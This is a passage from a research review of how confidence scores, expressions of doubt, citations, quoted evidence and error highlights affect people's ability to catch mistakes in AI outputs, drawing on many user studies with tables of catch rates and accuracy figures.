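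The eight chatbot users interviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interpreted confidence scores differently. One said a score could show "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the checking. Others thought a percentage measured how much of the answer was accurate or how closely it followed its source.

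### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but the score can be nearly worthless. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

A second method uses token probabilities. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. Answers longer than a letter are harder to score, because a model may split its probability between "16 hours" and "sixteen hours", which mean the same thing. For short answers, Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score.

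Software can also run the same question through a model several times and score each answer by how often it appears. If seven of ten attempts give "16 hours" and three give "ten minutes", "16 hours" scores 70%. The score measures consistency, so a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all ten attempts, giving it a score of 100%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is well calibrated if answers marked 70% are right 70% of the time, answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, and so on. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that are right:

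ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average score − share right|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a score of 90%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The other 40 have a score of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 points plus 0.4 × 5 points, or 8 points.

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, also used in the experiment on explanation length, which papers on AI models often call AUROC. It is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

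Suppose a system displays 90% beside every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its wrong answers have the same score as its right ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help reviewers find errors. A system that displayed 52% beside every right answer and 51% beside every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a reviewer who knew the pattern could find every error.

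Real scores fall between these extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews earlier work on factual questions and finds AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The stated confidence of the newer models that Shi and colleagues tested was no better, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68.

Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-scoring answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of them. A reviewer who relied on such a score to catch most of the errors would likewise spend much of the time checking correct answers.

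### How scores redirect effort

A reviewer with limited time would sensibly check low-scoring answers closely and skim the others. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors, and a reviewer without scores catches half of them. With scores, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in low-scoring answers and 20% of those in high-scoring answers. The number caught rises from 50 to 56 if 60 of the errors are in low-scoring answers, but falls to 44 if only 40 are.

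These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how confidence scores can help a reviewer catch more errors in total but fewer of the errors with high scores. In both cases, the reviewer finds only 20% of the high-scoring errors, compared with 50% without scores. If those errors do the most harm, the higher total doesn't make up for missing more of them.

Better models may not solve this problem. Yona and colleagues argue that honest signals of uncertainty can't reveal mistakes the model is confident about, and that only more knowledge can remove those mistakes. If developers mostly eliminate errors the model is unsure about, a larger share of the remaining errors will have high confidence scores.

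### Experiments with numerical scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to use the AI's instead. Some saw a well-calibrated confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar cases.

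People who saw confidence scores above 80% chose the AI's prediction more often than people who saw no score. Below 80%, the score made little difference. Showing the score also did not reliably improve the accuracy of people's final predictions. Cases with low scores were hard for people too, so when they doubted the AI, their own guess was no better. On cases with high scores, they seldom disagreed with the AI in the first place. The experiment measured how often people switched to the AI's prediction and how accurate their final predictions were, but not how often they caught the AI's errors.

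*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports figures from which catch rates can be calculated. In the experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could search the web or open the links in the model's answers. The table compares three of the four groups, each with 48 people. The scores came from the model's own statements and were shown as uncertainty.

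| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 52.8% | 18.0% |
| One score for the whole answer | 43.7% | 23.2% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 49.4% | 18.4% |

The single score seems to have made people worse on both measures, but the evidence for harm is weak, so the safest conclusion is that the scores did not help. Total accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, and a separate set of estimates in the paper puts the fall in the catch rate at only about three points. The researchers balanced the questions for both correctness and uncertainty, so the score may have been a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

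Scores for each step had a clearer effect on checking. People who saw them opened links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web less. One participant explained that the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. The scores appeared in a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments, so the diagram may have discouraged checking more than the scores did.

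### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when confidence scores are badly calibrated. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

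| Average score | Switched to the AI when it was wrong | Switched to the AI when it was right | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 30% | 17% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 27% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | 27% | 7.2 points |

The paper defines its switching rates ambiguously. The table treats them as shares of the photos the AI got wrong or right, which fits the other results. They are not catch rates, because they leave out people who had already chosen the AI's answer on their own.

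Inflated confidence scores made people follow more wrong suggestions without following more right ones. When asked whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, only 26% of those shown inflated scores chose "too high", compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people how well calibrated the scores were and gave them feedback during practice. Of the people shown inflated scores, 74% now recognised the overconfidence. The group switched to wrong suggestions 32% of the time instead of 41%, but also switched to right suggestions only 20% of the time instead of 27%. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 points for people shown accurate scores. Correcting the scores was therefore much more useful than warning people about them.

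*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), however, describes an earlier study in which people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This could happen if people were ignoring too much good advice. Overstating confidence would be risky in a review tool, because a reviewer who accepts more advice will probably accept more errors too.

### Words of doubt

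A model can also express uncertainty in its answer, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". By default, these phrases are a weak guide to errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found none in 75.3% of the models' wrong answers, so a reviewer who checked only the answers with words of doubt would miss three quarters of the errors. Answers with words of doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without them. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

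Two phrases that a developer might think mean the same thing can differ widely in how often they lead people to rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". After "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they relied on it 4% of the time.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. In two groups, a random half of the answers contained words of doubt, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong.

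| Answer shown | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI that never expressed doubt | 33.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 43.6% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 52.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 32.8% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 48.0% | 16.9% |

Doubt worded in the first person raised total accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The rise to 67.9% with impersonal doubt could be due to chance. The doubt was random, so it can't have pointed people to the errors. It probably helped by making them check more. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of those without.

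Within the first-person group, d' was roughly 1.3 for answers both with and without doubt. Adding doubt to an answer therefore seems to have made people more willing to reject it, but no better at judging whether it was right. With impersonal doubt, d' fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. These values are rough because they come from separate statistical estimates and the split between right and wrong answers was exploratory.

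The results also give no sign that confident-sounding errors became harder to catch. People in the first-person group caught 43.6% of the errors that came without words of doubt, compared with 33.0% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. Seeing doubt on some answers may have made them more careful with all of them. They might become less careful after hundreds of answers, especially if the doubt was a good guide to errors, but an experiment with eight questions can't test this.

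People without the AI did best, correctly answering 74.2% of all questions and 64.7% of those the AI got wrong. Nearly all of them searched the web. First-person doubt recovered only part of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's answers. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person doubt based on this study, but warns that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them with actual users.

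Words of doubt would be more useful if they matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the score, such as "I am not sure" with a low score, people judged more accurately which answers were right.

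However, their own answers did not improve, probably because, like the people predicting incomes, they had nothing better to replace an answer they doubted. This matters less in review if the reviewer only has to flag doubtful answers for an expert to correct.

### A guide to effort or a reason to accept

Tests with clinicians do not settle which effect is stronger. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When the display included the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These results do not show whether the physicians caught more errors or fewer. They may have saved time on correct outlines, or they may have checked incorrect ones less carefully.

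*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs, found that wrong AI predictions misled some participants. The researchers suspect that the displayed probabilities were partly responsible, but they did not test this separately. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study in which AI help led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores than when it did not. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

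The largest experiment measured only people's impressions of chatbot answers. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with confidence or source displays, and others had none. The displays had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

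A high score can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Even a small rise could matter if reviewers stop checking when they feel sure, but this result does not show that anyone stopped checking.

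The evidence that high scores encourage acceptance is stronger than the evidence that low scores help people find errors. Accepting an answer takes no extra work or knowledge, but a low score helps only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and the reviewer has the time and means to check the doubtful ones. The people in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the web, while those predicting incomes had little to rely on except their own guess.

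Telling reviewers what to check, as well as how uncertain the AI is, may help them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a tool that also explained each doubtful point and suggested what to do about it. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with the fuller tool. Both versions showed uncertainty, so the experiment did not test whether confidence cues are better than no cues.

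Developers can also use confidence scores without displaying them, by sending low-scoring items to human reviewers. Those reviewers may still follow the AI if they see its answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence items sent to people. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them more accurate on the items it got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. For low-confidence items, it may be better to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

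## Citations and retrieved evidence

Software can also show reviewers the material behind an AI's answer and leave more of the judgement to them. Warren and colleagues' chatbot experiment included a question about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice a day, but the wrong version of the answer gave 500 mg. To help a pharmacist check that answer, the software could put a small numbered link after the dose, print the sentence from the linked page that mentions the dose, or list what a web search returned without indicating whether 500 mg is right.

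The link takes the most work to check for a single claim, because the pharmacist has to open the page, find the passage on dosing and compare it with the answer. Until then, the pharmacist knows only that the AI attached a source, which may not support the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models. About 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six newer chatbots, when told to cite their sources, gave at least one web address in 85% to 98% of their answers about news. How often they cited sources did not indicate how accurate they were.

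A citation can also point to the right case but the wrong page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that AI models checking legal citations accepted ones with this error. A lawyer who confirmed only that the case exists and is on the right topic would miss it too.

A quotation beside the claim takes seconds to read, and software can confirm that it matches the source word for word. But an exact quotation can still mislead out of context. For example, the labetalol page might mention that some patients eventually take 500 mg twice a day, and quoting only those words would seem to confirm the wrong starting dose.

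A poor quotation can also make a sound claim look unsupported. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the quotations that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its clinical claims. An AI judge that searched the sections the model had read found full support for 85.1%. A strict reviewer who saw only the quotations would therefore reject many claims that the source supports.

A link or quotation doesn't show the reviewer a contrary source that the AI left out. A list of search results might, but it takes longer to read, and the reviewer has to work out the answer from it. The results also depend on the search terms, and a search for "labetalol 500 mg twice daily" tends to return pages that mention that dose.

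### How often people open sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked on a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Most of these people were probably looking for a quick answer rather than reviewing one, and the researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources.

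People look at sources more often when they are asked to judge an answer, but still not very often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%.

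People describe their own habits quite differently. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most commonly reported methods. The eight people interviewed gave some reasons for not checking sources. One said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. Others had followed links to pages that did not exist. The interviewees preferred displays with excerpts, which showed exactly what the AI had taken from the source.

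### Trust and what it leaves out

Citations can increase trust in an answer even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations picked at random from other people's questions.

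Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more, but that five citations increased trust no more than one did. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address counted as a check, even if the participant didn't read the source. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, which was not reliably different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

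People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. What they saw may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment can't show whether citations made people accept more wrong answers, because the researchers did not measure whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. The software found the relevant citations by searching the web after GPT-4 had finished writing, so even these were not the sources of the answers.

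A more detailed display can lower trust instead. PaperTrail, a tool for researchers who question an AI about scientific papers, splits each answer into separate claims and matches them with claims in the papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation can't do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface showed the source passage when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

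Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface, averaging 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22, but they did not edit the draft more. On a scale where 1 means they left the text unchanged, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. The researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

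The amount of editing is a poor measure of the share of errors people catch. Correcting one wrong number in a 300-word draft would hardly change the score, while rewriting a correct paragraph for style would change it a lot. PaperTrail might have helped people find errors without affecting this measure, or made them wary without helping them find any.

### Links, passages and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that measured error detection as well as confidence. In it, 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI that was wrong on half of them. They could click on links in the AI's answers but were asked not to search the web.

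| AI's answer came with | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Links to three sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. Links improved both measures when there was no explanation, but people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. On questions where the AI was wrong, adding links also raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were wrong.

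Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. People caught 37.0% of wrong answers when they clicked and 24.2% when they had links but did not click. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so this gap probably overstates the benefit of clicking. People also took about twice as long on questions where they clicked. Most of the linked pages were relevant and accurate, but people who opened them still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

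Software can save reviewers some of this work by finding the relevant passages. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, and a third had another AI's explanation of the answer. The first two columns below are calculated from the study's averages, and the times cover only answers that people judged correctly.

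| Material for checking | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25.4 seconds |

Neither total accuracy nor confidence differed reliably between the groups. The calculated d' was also similar, at about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. The displays therefore seem to have mainly changed how ready people were to object. An explanation made them accept nearly everything, while passages made them slightly more suspicious than the full article did.

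The explanation was unusually one-sided because the researchers had asked the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. They also excluded articles for which participants had not opened the material, so these catch rates cover only cases where participants opened it. In ordinary use, a passage already on the screen might have a larger advantage over an article that reviewers have to open.

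Three passages are probably enough to check an answer that names a location, but not always enough to check a summary. For example, a passage can confirm one threat to an animal without showing whether the AI missed another. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than people with passages, though that difference was not reliable.

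### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared these kinds of help in much more detail, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into its factual claims and searched the web for evidence. It then selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, and these scores were fairly well calibrated.

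The output had separate parts, so the researchers could show some and hide others. They assigned ten groups, averaging 72 people each, to different displays. One group had no AI help, but people in every group could research online. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. "Better" and "worse" mean reliable differences from the group without help, and "similar" means no reliable difference.

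| AI material shown | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (similar) | Similar | Similar |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (similar) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Similar | Better | Similar |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Similar | Better | Similar |
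| Verdict | Similar | Better | Similar |
| Verdict and confidence | Similar | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (similar) | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Similar | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases (debate) | 64.9% (similar) | Similar | Similar |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The "wrong" column covers the fact-checker's mistakes, which include calling true sentences false and false ones true.

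Search results with quoted evidence were the only help that reliably raised total accuracy, but the gain came almost entirely from sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be due to chance. There is therefore little sign that the evidence helped people avoid more of the fact-checker's mistakes, though it had the advantage of not leading them into more.

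Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quoted evidence raised accuracy further when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was about 16 points lower than with no help. If we treat the verdict as the output under review, d' (a measure of how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones) was about 0.85 without help, 1.18 with quoted evidence alone, and 0.95 with the reasoning and verdict added. Evidence alone therefore seems to have made people better at judging the sentences, while adding the reasoning and verdict mostly made them agree with the AI. Shi and colleagues found a similar loss when raters saw candidate answers with rationales.

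A fact-checker can find the right web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, in which case raters who see only the page can still reach the right answer. The quotations also seem to have mattered, because search results alone made no reliable difference despite including short extracts from each page. Raters may not have wanted to sort through the results.

The confidence score did little to protect people from wrong verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with its score still did worse than people without help. All 280 scores were 62% or lower, which the display seems to have labelled "low", since Jain and colleagues give "low (65%)" as an example. Every version also carried a warning that the information could be misleading.

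In the debate group, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The arguments neither helped nor misled them much. This was a weak test of debate because the researchers had not trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides. The display also had about twice as much text as any other, so raters may have ignored it.

The result for quoted evidence is promising but not very secure. A difference as large as the one found for evidence would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison with no help, but the researchers made nine such comparisons, one for each kind of help. The evidence group also did not do reliably better than most of the other groups with AI help.

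A second test gave less support for quoted evidence. The researchers offered new groups double pay if they rated at least 80% of sentences correctly. With this bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without help, but the difference was not reliable. The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts. People spent longer on each sentence with any form of help than without it, so quoted evidence did not save time here, unlike the retrieved passages in the study by Irons and colleagues.

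### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The 280 sentences matter because they were the ones where people could improve on the AI. Over the whole set, the AI fact-checker was more accurate than the average unassisted rater, so Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used human ratings for the rest.

The AI was right on about 169 (60.5%) of the 280 doubtful sentences, while the majority vote of several unassisted raters was right on about 200 (71.3%). (The 71.3% in the table above is the same by coincidence.) Using the human votes for these sentences therefore added about 30 correct judgements out of 1,918, raising total accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%.

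The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quoted evidence. These raters' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237, which is about 67 more than the AI got right. Their votes brought total accuracy to 91.3%.

The evidence can't be credited with the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The second set of ratings came later and was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had more practice. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so both totals are probably slightly higher than they would be on new sentences.

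Routing also limits what human review can achieve. The fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were in the 280 sentences sent to people. Nobody reviewed the other 125, because the AI was confident about them. Even if the human votes had been right on all 280 sentences, total accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

### When raters have had practice

Jain and colleagues later ran four more groups of about 470 people each, drawn from the same pool of raters. Individual raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%.

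Quoted evidence no longer made a reliable difference on those sentences. People who saw the full display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, about four points below people without help. The same display without the confidence score had no reliable effect.

Routing still worked with these raters, but total accuracy was almost the same with evidence (90.5%) as with unassisted majority votes (90.3%). This suggests that practice accounted for much of the earlier rise to 91.3%, although the two rounds collected different numbers of votes per sentence.

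Practised raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, which would make the AI's quotations less useful to them. Following its verdicts would also have hurt their accuracy more, because they now judged these sentences much better than the AI did. But the study did not follow the same people from one round to the next, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out. The AI fact-checker also stayed the same while the raters improved, so the results do not show whether a better one would have helped them.

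## Highlights and AI comments that point to suspected errors

Quoted evidence makes a claim easier to check, but reviewers of a long document still have to decide which claims to check. Software can suggest where to look by underlining a doubtful dose, drawing a box around a shadow on an X-ray, or commenting on a line of code. A confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which part to check.

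A mark can also draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the output, and they may assume that unmarked output has no errors.

### What pointing gains and loses

In an invented example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. A tool flags 60 of the wrong outputs and 180 correct ones. Reviewers check 80% of the flagged outputs and 20% of the others, and they recognise every error in the outputs they check. They make 344 checks in total.

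| | Wrong outputs | Caught with flags | Caught if reviewers spread 344 checks evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 48 | 20.6 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 34.4 |

With the flags, reviewers catch 56 errors in total, compared with about 34 for the same amount of work without them. But they catch only 8 of the 40 unflagged errors, compared with about 14 without the flags. On these numbers, the flags are worth having unless an unflagged error does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as a flagged one.

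The flags also change which errors reviewers miss. Errors that the tool doesn't flag make up about 40% of those reviewers miss without flags and 73% (32 of 44) of those they miss with flags.

The example assumes that flags change where reviewers check but not how many checks they make. Real flags might make reviewers check more or less overall. To find out, researchers have to separately count the errors reviewers catch in flagged and unflagged places.

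### Prompts and boxes on medical images

Long before today's AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection software that marked suspected cancers on mammograms. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, describe a study of these prompts by Alberdi and colleagues. When the software missed a cancer, readers who used it reported the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group without it. The missing prompt seems to have reassured them, although some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups.

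Bernstein and colleagues avoided that problem by having the same radiologists use every display. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three sessions, each X-ray came with a result of "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made 12 of these results wrong. They told the radiologists that the results from two of these sessions would stay in the patients' records and that the results from the third would not be kept. In one of the three sessions, a box also marked the suspicious area on every "abnormal" X-ray.

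The table covers the 12 X-rays with wrong results. It leaves out one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

| Display | Cancers missed (result wrongly "normal") | Needless follow-ups (result wrongly "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the result stayed on record, the radiologists missed fewer cancers with boxes than without them. This is surprising because the missed cancers had no box in any session. If boxes drew attention away from unmarked images, the radiologists should have missed more. The researchers suggest that boxes made the "abnormal" images quicker to read, which left the radiologists more attention for the others.

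The evidence for this is thin. Five radiologists and four cancers give only 20 readings per session, so the benefit of the box amounts to two or three readings. The box session also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times. The small fall in needless follow-ups with the box could be due to chance.

Radiologists ordered slightly fewer needless follow-ups when they believed the AI's result would not be kept. They may be less willing to overrule a mark if their disagreement is recorded. Two of the nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* likewise said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

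That study also found that marks helped inexperienced readers, who found all of the aneurysms with marks and 69% without them. The more experienced readers found nearly all of them either way. But false marks led the inexperienced readers to recommend 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9.

Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Readers may have saved some of that time by spending less on unmarked arteries, since they looked at the marks before the original images, and many showed little concern about aneurysms the software might miss. But the researchers chose the scans for their true and false marks, not for aneurysms the software had missed, so the experiment can't show whether faster reading would make readers overlook more of those.

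### Marking doubtful code

A tool can choose what to mark in text and code by finding tokens to which the language model assigned a low probability. This takes little extra computation, but a token's probability can be low just because a variable could have had several suitable names.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared these marks with marks on the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find those tokens, the researchers had six programmers correct each piece of code in advance and marked whatever at least four of them changed. This is close to a best case, since a real tool would have to predict the edits. Thirty other programmers then had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks with flawed code from OpenAI's Codex.

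| Marks | Tests passed | Average time | Marked tokens left unchanged | Unmarked tokens left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 9.3 minutes | not applicable | 79.3% |
| Low-probability tokens | 30.0% | 9.6 minutes | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 50.0% | 8.6 minutes | 35.3% | 87.1% |

Programmers were reliably faster when highlights marked code likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability tokens, which were often correct. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

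The study's averages suggest that good marks prompted more edits where they pointed without reducing edits elsewhere. In the last column, programmers with good marks left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged, while programmers without marks left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged. The second figure is lower because it includes the tokens most in need of editing, of which programmers without marks left 53.5% unchanged. By an approximate calculation, they left roughly 87% of the other tokens unchanged, the same as programmers with marks.

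A mark may still make a partial fix look complete. In one task, the code added an extra zero to every answer, and that zero was the only part marked as likely to be edited. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests provided, but the code still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who had this mark made the partial fix, as did two of the eleven who had no marks, so there is no good evidence that the mark caused the mistake.

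### Colouring unsupported claims

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) asked people to rank several ways of showing which parts of an answer are likely to be true. One design coloured every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, and another coloured only the parts with a factuality score below 0.5. Both could colour single words or whole phrases, such as just "500" or all of "500 mg twice a day" in an answer about labetalol.

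Warren and colleagues describe a study by Do and colleagues in which colouring text by factuality made answers easier to check and also increased trust. The higher trust is not clearly a benefit, because green text marks a claim as factual and so may discourage checking more than plain text would.

Some errors have no obvious place to mark. In interviews that Mei and colleagues held before building their tool, one participant noticed that a passage gave 1054 as the date of an observation but later gave 1968 as the first detection. Either date might look fine alone, so highlighting only one would not show the conflict. Omissions are even harder to mark because there is no text to highlight.

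In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) measured what people learned from marked answers. Twelve people used AI answers, many with inserted errors, to answer multiple-choice questions about fictional company documents, and they could open the documents to check.

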